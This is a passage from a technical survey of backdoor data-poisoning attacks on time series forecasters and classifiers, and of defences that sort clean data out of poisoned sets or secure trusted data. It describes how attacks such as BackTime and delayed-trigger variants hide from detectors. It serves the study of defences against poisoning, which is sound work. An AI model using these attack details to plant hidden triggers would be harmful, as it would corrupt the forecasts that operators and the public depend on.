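Lin and colleagues tested automatic checking directly. They trained two anomaly detectors, GDN and USAD, on the clean test portion of each dataset, then used them to look for the altered stretches in the poisoned training portion. Across five datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.498 to 0.645, where guessing gives 0.5. On PEMS03, GDN scored 0.545 and USAD 0.515.

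The result comes from only two detectors, but it is a problem for both sides of the argument. It supports the claim that altered stretches are hard to find. But the detectors already had a fifth of each series as a clean reference, so even a defender who obtains a trusted set may be unable to use it to find more clean data.

### The only label is what came next

If an attacker relabels a picture of a 3 as a 0, a second annotator can spot the wrong label without knowing anything about the attack. A forecaster's labels, however, come from the series itself, and nobody can recount last March's traffic to check them. This follows from how forecasters are trained, but nobody has tested how much it hinders an auditor in practice.

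Without a second label, the auditor can still check whether the recorded future looks plausible, but a careful attacker can prepare for that. In the attack on electricity forecasts in *Mind the Intention*, the attacker searches historical data for real segments that would lead the grid operator into costly decisions, then adjusts the most damaging ones slightly, within physical limits, to make the target pattern. The false future is therefore a slightly altered stretch of real data in the wrong place. For some of the poisoned examples, the attacker also picks moments whose true future already resembles the target, so that less has to change.

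The false values may also come some time after the trigger. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that delays the target pattern by a different amount on each channel. In its traffic example, a trigger at about 18:00 falsifies the forecasts for the detour routes at about 18:30 and for the main highway at about 19:00. An auditor who notices an unusual fluctuation on one road would have to search a range of later times on every road.

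Physical relations between sensors can sometimes replace a second label. Cars that pass one motorway sensor should reach the next, and real congestion takes time to travel. BackTime, however, starts the same cone-shaped pattern on every attacked road at the same moment. A check based on the road layout might therefore expose it, if the pattern stands out from normal variation. Lin and colleagues didn't try such a check, and an attacker who knew about it could stagger the patterns.

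### How far one alteration spreads

Because windows overlap, a single alteration enters many training examples. If the altered block is b steps long, the number of windows that contain at least one altered step is

L_in + L_out + b − 1

BackTime's trigger covers four time steps and its target pattern covers the next seven, so each injection spans b = 11 steps. If each window has 12 steps of history and 12 of future, one injection overlaps 12 + 12 + 11 − 1 = 34 windows.

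The figures below are calculations from Lin and colleagues' settings, not results that they report. A poisoning rate of 3% of time steps gives about 470 injections in the PEMS03 training data. Multiplied by 34, that makes about 16,000 contacts between injections and windows, slightly more than the number of windows in the training set. Some windows are hit more than once and others escape. If each step independently has a 3% chance of being an injection point, the share of windows that stay untouched on an attacked channel is

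0.97³⁴ ≈ 0.355

or about 35%.

The share depends on the attack and on the length of the forecast:

| Setting | Windows touched by one injection | Windows left untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Usual attack, 3% of steps | 34 | 35% |
| Half the usual rate, 1.5% of steps | 34 | 60% |
| Target pattern delayed by 5 steps | 39 | 30% |
| Forecast of 48 steps instead of 12 | 70 | 12% |

These variations are realistic. Lin and colleagues found that the attack still worked at the 1.5% rate, and five steps is the longest delay at which a seven-step pattern still fits in a 12-step forecast. Nguyen and colleagues tested 48-step forecasts, but the attack itself was weaker at that length.

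A defender who picks a stretch of the series blindly will almost never get a clean one. The 808 consecutive steps behind 5% of the training windows are clean only if the attacker used none of 818 possible injection points, which has a probability of 0.97⁸¹⁸, or about 1 in 66 billion. Even a single day of readings has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of being clean.

The independence assumption fits the Random attack, which chooses its times at random, better than it fits BackTime, which poisons the moments that a clean model forecasts worst. In traffic data, those moments probably cluster around rush hours and accidents, so BackTime may leave quiet nights almost untouched. The true share of clean windows could then be well above 35%. A defender who guessed this could build a clean set from nights, but it would contain little information about the hours when forecasts matter most.

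Many of the touched windows also do little to teach the model the backdoor. One injection touches 34 windows, but only seven meet Lin and colleagues' condition for an active backdoor, which requires the whole trigger in the window's history and at least one step of the target pattern in its future. Of those seven, just one has the complete pattern in its future. The 27 windows that fail the condition contain false readings but not a trigger followed by its target.

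By this looser standard, about 81% of windows are harmless, since 0.97⁷ ≈ 0.81. But in an unchecked sample of 785 windows, the remaining 19% amounts to about 150 that would teach the backdoor. That is far too many, because contamination of 1% or less was enough to break the most fragile of the image defences that Zeng and colleagues tested.

Overlap has one advantage for the defender. Once someone has verified 808 consecutive steps, all 785 windows inside them are clean. If the 785 windows shared no steps, someone would have to verify 18,840 steps, more than the whole training series contains. It therefore makes sense to verify periods of time instead of individual examples, provided that the defender can secure or check a whole period.

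### Clean channels inside poisoned windows

An attack on 30% of the channels leaves 251 of the 358 PEMS03 sensors untouched, so a poisoned window is mostly clean. Defences that score whole windows perform poorly, which gives this argument some empirical support. However, their results show how hard it is to detect or remove a backdoor rather than how hard it is to assemble a clean set.

Partial poisoning may even make it easier to assemble a clean set. Under the same assumptions as before, only 35% of complete windows are untouched. If the defender judges each channel separately, the untouched share rises to 70% + 30% × 35.5%, or about 81%. A defender who accepts only complete untouched windows therefore discards much usable data.

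The defender may also know something about where each channel comes from. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that a real attacker could control every input variable, because the variables typically come from several sources. A city might combine readings from its own road sensors with readings from a national highway agency. If an intruder has reached only the city's systems, the agency's channels are trustworthy throughout. Attackers may also have a reason to leave some channels alone. When Lin and colleagues raised the share of attacked channels, the attack first became stronger and then weaker, possibly because the relations among many channels are harder to learn.

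But trusted channels can only partly replace trusted windows. Clean readings from the highway don't show how a side street behaves when nobody tampers with its sensor, and the attacker may want to control the side street's forecast. Fine-tuning on the trusted channels might still weaken the backdoor in the other channels, since a forecaster shares many of its weights across channels. None of the defences that Nguyen and colleagues adapted for their comparison uses this approach.

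### Drift and new data

Traffic data verified in March is still untampered in December, but it may no longer resemble current traffic, for example because a new junction has opened or an engineer has recalibrated the sensors. Fine-tuning on the March data would then pull the forecaster back towards the old conditions, and a detector that uses March as its baseline could flag genuine changes. The organisers of a European Space Agency competition on backdoored forecasters similarly noted that drift and spacecraft manoeuvres can look like poisoning.

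Nguyen and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect. They trained forecasters on poisoned PEMS03 data and then changed the test data in three ways:

- They multiplied every reading by 1.1 or 1.2.
- They raised every reading by 0.1 or 0.2 of its channel's standard deviation.
- They added a gradual rise that reached the same amounts by the end of the test period.

PDB, one of the defences in this test, uses reserved clean examples. Its average rating was 0.640 without any shift and between 0.605 and 0.641 with one. The largest shift raised its clean error by 28%, from 19.763 to 25.240, but the undefended model's clean error also rose by 28%, from 18.416 to 23.590. There is therefore little sign that the shift harmed PDB more than it harmed the undefended model.

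The shifts were mild, however, and the clean examples came from the same period as the rest of the training data, so the test didn't isolate the age of the clean set. On daily exchange rates from 1990 to 2016, which change far more over time, PDB raised the average clean error by 62%, compared with less than 8% on PEMS03. Nearly all of the increase came from FEDformer and TimesNet, while SimpleTM's error rose by only 5%, so drift may not be the main cause. A proper test would repair the same poisoned model with clean sets of different ages. Nguyen and colleagues didn't run one, so it is sensible to claim that a clean set becomes less useful as it ages, but the rate hasn't been measured.

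The last argument is that verifying a clean set once doesn't show that data collected later is clean. Nguyen and colleagues point out that forecasters usually run continuously and update their forecasts as readings arrive. They use this to argue for fast defences, but it also makes a clean set harder to maintain. If the operator retrains the model every month, each month's readings give the attacker another chance to plant a backdoor, so the operator has to keep verifying new data. Keeping 5% of the new PEMS03 data verified would mean checking or securing about eight hours of readings from all 358 sensors every week.

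Retraining can also help the defender. When an attacker activates an existing backdoor, they write only the trigger into the live feed, and the sensors then record what actually happens. If those readings later enter the training data, the model trains on a trigger followed by ordinary values, which should weaken the backdoor. The exception is when the false forecast changes what happens. Liu and colleagues imagine an attacker using false predictions of congestion to send drivers onto other routes, where the sensors would record the real jams that result. Nobody has tested either effect.

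### Where a trusted set could come from

All six arguments are reasons why it is hard to extract a trusted set from a suspect series, but they are much weaker if the defender can get trusted data some other way. Nguyen and colleagues themselves recommend combining defences with data provenance, a record of where data came from and who has handled it. They don't estimate the resources this would take, so for the options below only the kind of resources needed is clear, not the amount.

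| Source | Main cost | Tampering it could miss | Where drift defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second, independent sensor | Duplicate equipment and maintenance | Changes smaller than the sensors' normal disagreement | When the two sensors' calibrations move apart |
| Sensors that sign their readings | New devices and management of their keys | Staged events, or a device compromised before it signs | When old signed data no longer matches current conditions, unless collection continues |
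| An archive from before the attack | Secure storage, and an investigation to date the break-in | An earlier break-in that nobody discovered | After any lasting change since the archive ended |
| A simulation | Building and calibrating the simulator | Poisoned data used in the calibration | When the real system changes and the simulator doesn't |

A second sensor supplies the independent label that forecasting data lacks. When Wu and Keogh built their own collection of test series, they confirmed a faint anomaly in a patient's pulse trace by checking an electrocardiogram recorded at the same time, which clearly showed the irregular heartbeat. To detect BackTime this way, the two sensors would normally have to agree to within 0.4 standard deviations, because a larger difference would hide both the trigger and the target pattern. The sensors also need separate connections and storage, or one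 intruder could alter both records in the same way.

If a sensor cryptographically signs each reading, any later change to the value invalidates the signature. This protects the data in transit and in storage, but it can't show that the recorded event was genuine. Liu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could create a trigger physically by controlling the flow of traffic at a junction. The sensor would sign those readings like any others. Poisoning the training data this way would be far harder than activating a backdoor, because at the usual poisoning rates the attacker would have to stage the trigger and the false future that follows it about 470 times on about 107 roads. Signing would therefore block the most practical way of poisoning the training data, but an attacker could still create a trigger in live traffic.

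An old archive is probably the easiest source to obtain for an operator who already keeps offline backups, but it is hard to know how old the archive has to be. Liu and colleagues consider organisations that train on public or externally supplied datasets, which may have been poisoned before they arrived. In that case, the organisation has no copy of the data that predates the attack. Even an archive that does predate the attack is the option most exposed to drift, because the defender can't update it without adding data from the period under suspicion.

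A simulation avoids the attacker's data only if its designers don't tune it to the suspect series. It also has to reproduce the ordinary behaviour the forecaster needs. Fine-tuning on simulated traffic that is too smooth could remove the backdoor but also make the forecasts worse.

The defender could also secure the feed for a limited period and collect a new set under supervision, perhaps with temporary sensors. The time needed depends mostly on how often the series is sampled. Matching the 5% of training windows used by the fine-tuning defences would take less than three days for PEMS03, which has a reading every five minutes, and about three weeks for ETTm1, which has one every 15 minutes. The exchange-rate dataset would need about 250 daily readings, which would take most of a year to collect, and the oldest might be out of date by the end. "Prohibitively expensive" may be a fair description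 of a trusted set for a series that is sampled rarely and changes quickly, but it seems too strong for a road network that can secure its sensors for a few days.

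## The case for sorting clean data out of a poisoned set

An operator who can't secure the sensors or find an old archive still has the suspect dataset, and most of its examples are usually clean. Sorting defences use no outside data to divide this dataset into a probably clean part, the reliable pool, and a probably poisoned part. If the division is accurate, the defender can train on the reliable pool or use it in a defence that needs a clean set. Researchers have developed nearly all sorting defences for classification, first of images and later of time series.

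### The mark that poisoning leaves

Sorting assumes that poisoned examples behave differently from clean ones in training. They should, because a backdoor works only if the model learns something from them that it doesn't learn from clean examples. For example, a picture of a 3 with a checkerboard in the corner and the label 0 has a feature that no clean picture has, and a label that doesn't match its content.

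People can spot some of these examples. Zeng and colleagues asked 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies to find the 100 poisoned images in sets of 1,000. When the attack changed labels, with or without a trigger, the inspectors missed about a tenth of the poisoned images. When it altered the picture but left the label correct, they missed more than 86%. They also rejected 9% of the clean images. For attacks that change both picture and label, a set these inspectors approved would be about 1.3% poisoned. I-BAU, the most fragile of the backdoor-removal methods discussed earlier, failed when its set was 0.8% poisoned.

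How accurately an automatic method must sort the data depends on how the defender will use the result. A defender who wants a small clean set only needs to find a few hundred examples that are certainly clean, and can leave the rest unsorted. A few hundred certainly poisoned examples may be enough to make a trained model forget a backdoor. Training a new model on the examples judged clean requires the most accurate sorting, because nearly every poisoned example has to be excluded.

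### Outlying internal features

Tran, Li and Madry proposed one of the earliest sorting methods, spectral signatures, in 2018. It looks for the mark in the features that a model computes internally:

1. Train a model on the whole suspect dataset and record each example's features in a late layer.
2. For each class, find the direction v in which the features vary most. In mathematical terms, v is the top eigenvector of their covariance matrix.
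3. Score each example by its distance from the class average along v.
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train again.

score(x) = |(features of x − class average) · v|

After an attack, the class "0" contains real 0s and pictures of other digits stamped with the trigger. The trigger determines the label of the stamped pictures, so the model represents it strongly and the class splits into two clusters. The direction of greatest variation should then run from one cluster to the other. A small poisoned cluster lies far from the average and scores highly, but two clusters of equal size lie equally far from the average and get similar scores.

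Zeng and colleagues tested whether the lowest scores identify clean images. They poisoned a third of one class in CIFAR-10 with BadNets and picked the 100 images of that class with the lowest scores. About 24 of the 100 were poisoned, compared with about 33 expected from a random draw. On some attacks that leave labels correct, the method did worse than a random draw.

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and retested some of the methods at their default settings. On CIFAR-100, the average attack success rate after spectral filtering was 41.4% when 0.5% of the data was poisoned and 95.3% when 20% was. Small classes may explain part of this increase. Each class has only 500 genuine training images, so if all the poisoned images carry one label, poisoning 20% of the data would add 10,000 images to that class and make the genuine ones the outliers.

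### Loss that falls too fast

Anti-backdoor learning (ABL), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2021, instead uses how quickly the model learns each example. A rule that links a fixed trigger to one label is much simpler than a rule that tells dogs from cats, so the model learns the poisoned examples early. Their loss, the error that training tries to reduce, falls sooner than that of clean examples.

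Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series*, ran ABL as follows:

1. Train on all the data for 20 epochs, or passes through the dataset.
2. Isolate the 1% of examples with the lowest loss.
3. Train on all the data for another 60 epochs to restore accuracy.
4. Unlearn the isolated examples for 20 epochs, by changing the weights so that the error on them rises.

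A modified loss widens the gap before the isolation step:

modified loss = sign(L − γ) × L

Here L is the ordinary loss of an example and γ is a threshold. Once L falls below γ, the sign changes and training pushes the loss up. Clean examples, which the model learns slowly, should stay near γ, while the easiest examples still stand out.

ABL doesn't have to find every poisoned example. At a poisoning rate of 10%, CIFAR-10 contains 5,000 poisoned images, and ABL isolates only 500. Unlearning those 500 is meant to break the link between the trigger and the label for the rest too. Across nine attacks on CIFAR-10, ABL lowered the average attack success rate from 98.55% to 8.58% with almost no loss of accuracy. NAD, which used 5% of the data as a clean set, lowered it to 17.09% and lost nearly six percentage points of accuracy.

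A high early loss is poor evidence that an example is clean. Under an attack that shuffles labels, when Zeng and colleagues chose the images with the highest early losses as their clean set, it contained four and a half times as many wrongly labelled images as a random draw. An image with a random wrong label is hard to learn, so its loss stays high. Low loss can point to a backdoor, but high loss can come from a difficult clean example or from a different kind of tampering.

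### Disagreement between two parts of the data

Zeng and colleagues' own method, Meta-Sift, treats high loss as the sign of poison, whereas ABL treats low loss as the sign. They differ because the loss on a poisoned example depends on what the model was trained on. A model trained on the whole dataset has learned the trigger, so its loss on poisoned examples is low. If the model was trained only on clean data, it has not learned the trigger, and its loss is high on an example such as a picture of a 3 labelled 0.

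The defender doesn't know which data is clean, so Meta-Sift searches for the division of the dataset whose two parts disagree most. Let B be the part that the defender treats as clean. The problem has two levels:

choose B to maximise the total loss of the model θ*(B) on the examples outside B,

where θ*(B) is the model with the lowest total loss on the examples inside B

B must contain the same number of examples from each class and at least half of the dataset, because the method assumes that poisoned examples are a minority.

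Nobody could train a model for every possible B. Zeng and colleagues therefore give each example i a weight v_i between 0 and 1, which stands for how likely it is to belong in B:

maximise Σ (1 − v_i) · L(θ*(v), example i), where θ*(v) minimises Σ v_i · L(θ, example i)

A small extra network calculates each weight from the example's loss. The procedure is:

1. Train the classifier on all the data for one epoch, with every weight set to 1.
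2. Take a batch of examples and make a trial training step with the current weights.
3. Adjust the weight network so that the low-weight examples have a higher loss after the trial step.
4. Make the training step again, this time for real, with the new weights.
5. Stop after one pass through the data, and repeat everything from the start with other random seeds.
6. Crop, rotate, flip and blur each image at random, average its weights over all the runs, and select the images with the highest averages in each class.

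On CIFAR-10 the method took about 500 seconds. Zeng and colleagues used it to select 1,000 images under each of twelve attacks, and none of the selected images was poisoned. It also selected only clean images from three ten-class subsets of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. None of the five other automatic methods was nearly as consistent.

The selected images also worked in place of a trusted clean set. On traffic signs poisoned with BadNets, the attack still succeeded 96.55% of the time after I-BAU was run with 1,000 images drawn at random from the poisoned data. With 1,000 images from Meta-Sift, the rate was 10.65%, slightly below the 12.58% that I-BAU reached with a trusted set. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the selected images work slightly better than ordinary clean ones because they are unusually consistent, having kept high weights through all the random changes.

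Selecting for consistency favours typical images and leaves out unusual ones. The method also can't select very many images before poisoned ones get in. On the traffic signs, this began at about 2,000 images, or 5% of the dataset, under the hardest attack, and at about 4,000 under label flipping. Zeng and colleagues say that 5% is enough for most defences that need a clean set, but too little to train a good model on directly.

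The results of Abad and colleagues' retest are more confusing. On the full ImageNet, Meta-Sift was the only defence that kept the attack success rate at 1% or less with accuracy between 66% and 80%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was about 12% even without an attack, and the attack success rate rose from 8.3% to 68.3% as the poisoning rate increased from 0.5% to 20%. Meta-Sift assumes that poisoned samples are a minority, which might explain the rise, because at a poisoning rate of 1% they already make up about half of the target class on CIFAR-100. But this doesn't explain why the method did best on ImageNet, where a rate of 0.5% would put about 6,400 poisoned images in a class with 1,300 genuine ones.

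Researchers disagree about whether clean or poisoned examples are more stable under perturbation. Zeng and colleagues average over random changes to an image because they expect the model's response to clean examples to be more stable. *Mellivora Capensis* (2024), which also trains on poisoned data without a clean set, starts from the finding that poisoned examples are more stable. Both could be true for different perturbations. Cropping may cut off a trigger in the corner of an image, while a little noise over the whole image may leave it working. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which examples a given perturbation will affect more.

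### From a few clean seeds to none

Some sorting methods need a little trusted data to get started. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents ASD, which starts with ten clean "seed" images per class, or 100 in total for CIFAR-10. ASD keeps a clean pool and a polluted pool and moves examples between them during training. At first it sorts by loss, which tends to leave difficult clean images in the polluted pool. To recover them, it makes a temporary copy of the model, trains the copy for one epoch on the whole poisoned dataset, and measures how much each example's loss falls. Poisoned examples are easy to learn, so their loss falls quickly. ASD therefore adds the examples whose loss falls least to the clean pool.

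One hundred images are far easier to check than the 2,500 in a 5% clean set, but someone still has to confirm that they are clean. Gao and colleagues also propose taking the seeds from a different, well-known dataset. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) also starts from a small clean subset and gradually enlarges it, but for models built on a pretrained network that may itself contain a backdoor.

An existing model can also do the sorting. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses CLIP, a model that relates images to text, to separate out a clean subset for methods such as fine-pruning. The defender then has to trust CLIP instead of a clean dataset. Zeng and colleagues note that CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs collected from the internet, the kind of source that prompted their concern about poisoning.

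#### Learning the backdoor first

Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, use no seeds. Earlier methods tried to build a model of clean behaviour and compare examples with it, but clean behaviour is the hard part to learn. Their method, HARVEY, deliberately trains a model that knows the backdoor and little else, then treats whatever that model finds easy as poisoned. It has four stages:

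1. Train an ordinary model on all the data for 20 epochs. Provisionally label the half with the lowest loss as poisoned and the other half as clean.
2. Start a new reference model. In each round, train it on the most suspicious examples for ten epochs, make it unlearn the provisionally clean ones for one epoch, and use it to sort the dataset again. Half of the examples that it marks as poisoned go into the next round.
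3. Recover clean examples that the final reference model has wrongly marked as poisoned. This model is so biased towards the attacker's label that it finds many genuine images of that class easy too. The reference model from the first round still knows something about ordinary images and can separate them.
4. Train a new model, in the normal way, on everything now marked as clean.

To sort the examples, HARVEY uses a measure called reverse cross-entropy. For an example x with recorded label y, it reduces to

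loss = C × (1 − p(y|x))

where p(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label and C is a constant. HARVEY puts the boundary at C/2, so an example counts as poisoned if the reference model gives its label a probability above one half.

Zhao and Wressnegger argue that this loss separates the two groups better than ordinary cross-entropy, which is −log p(y|x). But both losses fall as p(y|x) rises, so for any one model they put the examples in the same order. The real advantage of reverse cross-entropy is that its fixed range has an obvious midpoint to use as the cut-off, whereas ordinary cross-entropy has no upper limit and someone has to choose the cut-off.

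Five of the six attacks poisoned 10% of the training data. The sixth, which leaves labels correct, poisoned half of the target class on CIFAR-10 and all of it on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. For each defence, the table shows the success rate of the attack it handled worst. None of the five defences needs a clean set. DBD and D-ST sort the data in fixed proportions, and CBD tries to suppress the backdoor during training.

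| Dataset and model | ABL | DBD | D-ST | CBD | HARVEY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network (WRN16-1) | 10.27% | 100% | 99.97% | 85.12% | 1.83% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 55.81% | 100% | 99.72% | 69.10% | 1.43% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet34 | 99.99% | 100% | 97.63% | 17.54% | 0.48% |

Each of the four older methods works against some attacks and fails completely or substantially against others. HARVEY works against all of them, and its accuracy is always within about 1.5 percentage points of the undefended model's. The results on the small network are the best support for learning the backdoor first. According to Zhao and Wressnegger, D-ST did poorly there because a small network can't fully learn the clean task, though it can still learn a trigger.

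HARVEY finds nearly all the poison by discarding a good deal of clean data. On the small network, it caught 99.5% of the images poisoned by the WaNet attack, but half of the images it discarded were clean, which removed about 5,000 clean images, or a ninth of the total. Accuracy fell by only 1.16 percentage points, probably because CIFAR-10 has plenty of similar images. Losing clean data would do more harm in a dataset with few examples of the conditions that matter most.

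At the usual 10% poisoning rate, the attack also adds 5,000 poisoned images to a class of about the same size. This would break Meta-Sift's assumption that poison is a minority, but it makes the backdoor easier to learn, which may help HARVEY. The clean-label test on Tiny-ImageNet is harder in this respect, because poisoning one whole class affects only 0.5% of the dataset. HARVEY still caught 99% of the poisoned images.

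#### Combining content with loss

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-perspective Splitting Defense*, also dispense with seeds. They see two weaknesses in earlier seed-free methods: costly analysis of features, and poor use of clean examples that are hard to learn. Their method, BSD, sorts the data in two ways:

- Open-set recognition, a technique for deciding whether an input belongs to any class the model knows, sorts the examples by content. A stamped 3 with the label 0 still looks like a 3.
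- An auxiliary "altruistic" model sorts them by their loss statistics, or how difficult they are to learn.

BSD also uses the attacker's target label, which Shen and colleagues consider easier to find than the poisoned examples. Knowing that label narrows the search to a single class.

Each check should make up for some of the other's errors. A difficult clean image may have a suspicious loss but content that matches its label. An attack that leaves labels correct defeats the comparison of content and label, but the loss may still reveal it if the trigger is easy to learn.

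Shen and colleagues report that BSD beats existing defences by more than 20% on average in defence effectiveness rating, the classification counterpart of FDER. But a defence can do well on average and still fail completely against one attack, as the HARVEY comparison shows. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect would also need to know the defence's worst result.

### Sorting labelled time series

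Jiang and colleagues extended ABL to time series classification with E2ABL, which they describe as the first backdoor defence for time series models. E2ABL adds a second classifier, or "head", to the early layers of the network. These layers can learn a simple trigger but not the full task, so the extra head captures the backdoor.

1. Train the extra head alone on all the data for two epochs.
2. Rank the examples by how fast their loss has fallen, and mark the fastest 20% as suspicious.
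3. Train the main head on the other 80%, and the extra head on the suspicious examples.
4. Take the most suspicious 1% of the dataset, replace their labels with the main head's best guess other than the attacker's label, and train the main head on these too.
5. Repeat the ranking after every epoch, and remove the extra head when training ends.

The ranking uses

Δ = Σ (L_i − L_{i−1}) / (i − 1)², summed from the second epoch onwards

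where L_i is the example's loss in epoch i. The most negative values are the most suspicious, and the division makes early falls count most. The relabelling in step 4 replaces ABL's unlearning. Where the guess is right, the model learns that the trigger means nothing. Even a wrong guess breaks the link between the trigger and the attacker's label.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on spoken Arabic digits, heart traces (ECG5000) and hand gestures (UWave), with 10% of the recordings poisoned. Each cell gives the attack success rate and then the accuracy, averaged over three attacks.

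| Defence | ArabicDigits | ECG5000 | UWave |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.40% / 74.96% | 91.00% / 90.90% | 92.64% / 82.96% |
| Fine-pruning | 42.40% / 61.80% | 36.03% / 63.53% | 32.54% / 72.58% |
| NAD | 30.69% / 69.64% | 23.83% / 72.53% | 21.79% / 75.89% |
| ABL | 9.44% / 81.53% | 4.23% / 92.40% | 6.34% / 86.70% |
| E2ABL | 6.52% / 82.90% | 3.07% / 95.73% | 5.69% / 90.66% |

In these tests, ABL and E2ABL, which use no clean data, beat both methods that rely on it. The order was reversed in forecasting, where fine-pruning and NAD gave some protection, and ABL and spectral signatures gave almost none. The fact that the data is sequential therefore can't by itself explain why sorting fails in forecasting. A poisoned recording in these tests is a complete example with a false label, much like a stamped image, whereas a forecasting window may contain only part of a trigger on some of its channels.

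However, two of the three attacks, both versions of TimeTrojan, are rather crude. They lowered accuracy on clean recordings, in one case from 86.24% to 69.12%, and an owner might notice such a drop without any defence. The third, TSBA-B, generates a different trigger for each recording and lowered the ArabicDigits model's accuracy by less than three points. It was also the hardest to remove. After E2ABL, its success rates were still 16.89% on ArabicDigits, 8.60% on ECG5000 and 14.64% on UWave, compared with 24.11%, 10.80% and 15.34% after ABL.

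E2ABL does little harm when the training data is clean. Its accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of ordinary training on all three time series datasets, while ABL lost 1.3 to 2.3 points. A defender with no evidence of an attack could therefore use E2ABL as a precaution.

#### Unlearning the strongest responses

Dong, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *TrojanTime*, present an attack that plants a backdoor in a finished time series classifier without any access to its training data, and then a defence against it. They found that inputs with the trigger produce unusually strong responses in the last layers of a successfully attacked model. The defender ranks the available examples by the size of these responses, treats the top 5% as poisoned and trains for 20 epochs with

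loss = error on the remaining examples − α × (error on the isolated examples)

The value of α starts at 10, so that unlearning dominates, and falls to 1. The figures below are averages over two classifiers and three types of trigger.

| Dataset | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG5000 | 74.9% | 15.1% | 93.6% | 93.1% |
| TwoPatterns | 48.6% | 2.5% | 86.1% | 93.6% |
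| Coffee | 76.9% | 29.5% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| BirdChicken | 93.3% | 53.3% | 70.8% | 70.0% |

The defence works well on the first two datasets, and on TwoPatterns it even recovers some of the accuracy lost to the attack. Dong and colleagues blame the failures on the size of the other training sets, which have only about 20 recordings, so the top 5% is a single recording.

Some of the defence's successes on Coffee are only apparent. After the fixed-trigger attack, one classifier, LSTMFCN, had 100% accuracy and an 84.6% attack success rate. The defence reduced the attack success rate to 0%, but accuracy fell to 46.4%. Coffee has two classes, so this is worse than guessing, and a model that gave every recording the same harmless label would score about as well.

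It is also unclear who could use this defence. It needs a dataset in which some recordings contain the trigger, and Dong and colleagues isolated 5% of the recordings in tests where 10% were poisoned. But their attacker changes only the finished model, so the original training data is clean. A victim who holds that data already has a clean set, and one who only downloaded the model may never have seen a recording with the trigger.

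### What the defender still has to know

ABL, Meta-Sift, HARVEY and E2ABL take no clean data as input, but they do have settings. The researchers who chose or tested those settings had poisoned the data themselves, so they could see which values worked. Abad and colleagues found that most defences use values their designers chose by experiment, with no clear way to choose them in an unknown situation.

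The most important setting is usually how much data to treat as poisoned or clean:

| Defence | Setting | When it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ABL | Unlearns 1% of the data | Far less than 1% is poisoned, so it mostly unlearns clean examples |
| E2ABL | Treats 20% as suspicious | More than 20% is poisoned, so some must enter the reliable pool |
| TrojanTime's defence | Unlearns 5% | Far less than 5% is poisoned, or the dataset is very small |
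| Meta-Sift | Selects 1,000 examples | The dataset is small, or poison is the majority in a class |
| HARVEY | Splits at a probability of one half | The backdoor is no easier to learn than the clean task |

Jiang and colleagues mention attacks that work at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. On CIFAR-10 that would be 50 images, so at least 450 of the 500 images that ABL unlearns would be clean. E2ABL's 20% comes from an assumption in the ABL work that attackers poison less than that. When Jiang and colleagues varied the size of the reliable pool on CIFAR-10, they found that even fewer than five poisoned images in it noticeably raised the attack success rate, which they could see only because they had the trigger.

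HARVEY's midpoint removes one such choice. Zhao and Wressnegger acknowledge that they could have improved the results of an alternative loss by tuning its threshold, but only if they knew which samples were poisoned. It is less clear how a defender would choose the number of rounds. Zhao and Wressnegger use graphs of the attack success rate and the share of poisoned images found to judge that sorting settles after about ten rounds, but a real defender can't draw either graph. A defender could instead count how many examples still move between the two groups each round, which needs no outside knowledge.

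An obvious way to choose settings is to compare accuracy on held-out data, but this works only if the held-out data is clean. Take Zhao and Wressnegger's ResNet18 under the BadNets attack. The undefended model is right on 93.80% of clean images and gives the attacker's label to 100% of triggered ones. With HARVEY, the figures are 93.34% and 0.56%. Suppose the defender checks both models on a validation set in which 10% of the images are triggered and carry the attacker's label:

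undefended: 0.9 × 93.80% + 0.1 × 100% = 94.4%

with HARVEY: 0.9 × 93.34% + 0.1 × 0.56% = 84.1%

The repaired model appears to be ten points worse, so a defender who trusted the comparison would keep the backdoor. Validating on the reliable pool instead would avoid this if the pool were clean, but the defender is still trying to find out whether it is. Abad and colleagues assume throughout that the defender has a clean held-out set for measuring accuracy, which they call a standard assumption in the literature.

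When Abad and colleagues retested defences at default settings, most varied widely from one dataset to another, which suggests that fixed settings don't suit every dataset. NAD and PDB, which both use clean data, gave the most consistent results on MNIST and CIFAR-100. This contradicts Jiang and colleagues' finding that ABL beats NAD. Abad and colleagues concede that default settings may be unfair to methods that need tuning, but a defender without clean data or a known attack has no sound basis for tuning them.

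E2ABL gives some grounds for optimism. Jiang and colleagues used the same 80% pool and 1% relabelling rate on two image datasets and three time series datasets, and the method worked on all five. But every attack poisoned 10% of the data, half the 20% that E2ABL sets aside as suspicious.

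## A forecasting defence that builds its own clean pool

Sorting worked on labelled recordings, but two sorting methods that need no clean data, spectral signatures and ABL, barely weakened backdoors in forecasters. TimeGuard, which Nguyen and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, also sorts a poisoned dataset with no clean data to start from. Unlike the earlier methods, it evaluates each channel separately and compares the shapes of windows as well as their losses.

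### Diluted signals and converging losses

Defences that score whole windows fail because the clean channels dominate each score, which Nguyen and colleagues call signal dilution. On the Weather dataset, they measured how closely each window resembles its nearest neighbours, one channel at a time. Poisoned windows were unusually close to their neighbours on the attacked channels, but not on the clean ones.

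Sorting by loss fails for a different reason. The gap in early loss that ABL relies on soon disappears. When Nguyen and colleagues tracked FEDformer's training on Weather under the BackTime attack, the losses of poisoned and clean windows converged within the first few epochs. ABL and ESTI, which both split the data by loss, had an average FDER of 0.497 on PEMS03, slightly worse than no defence.

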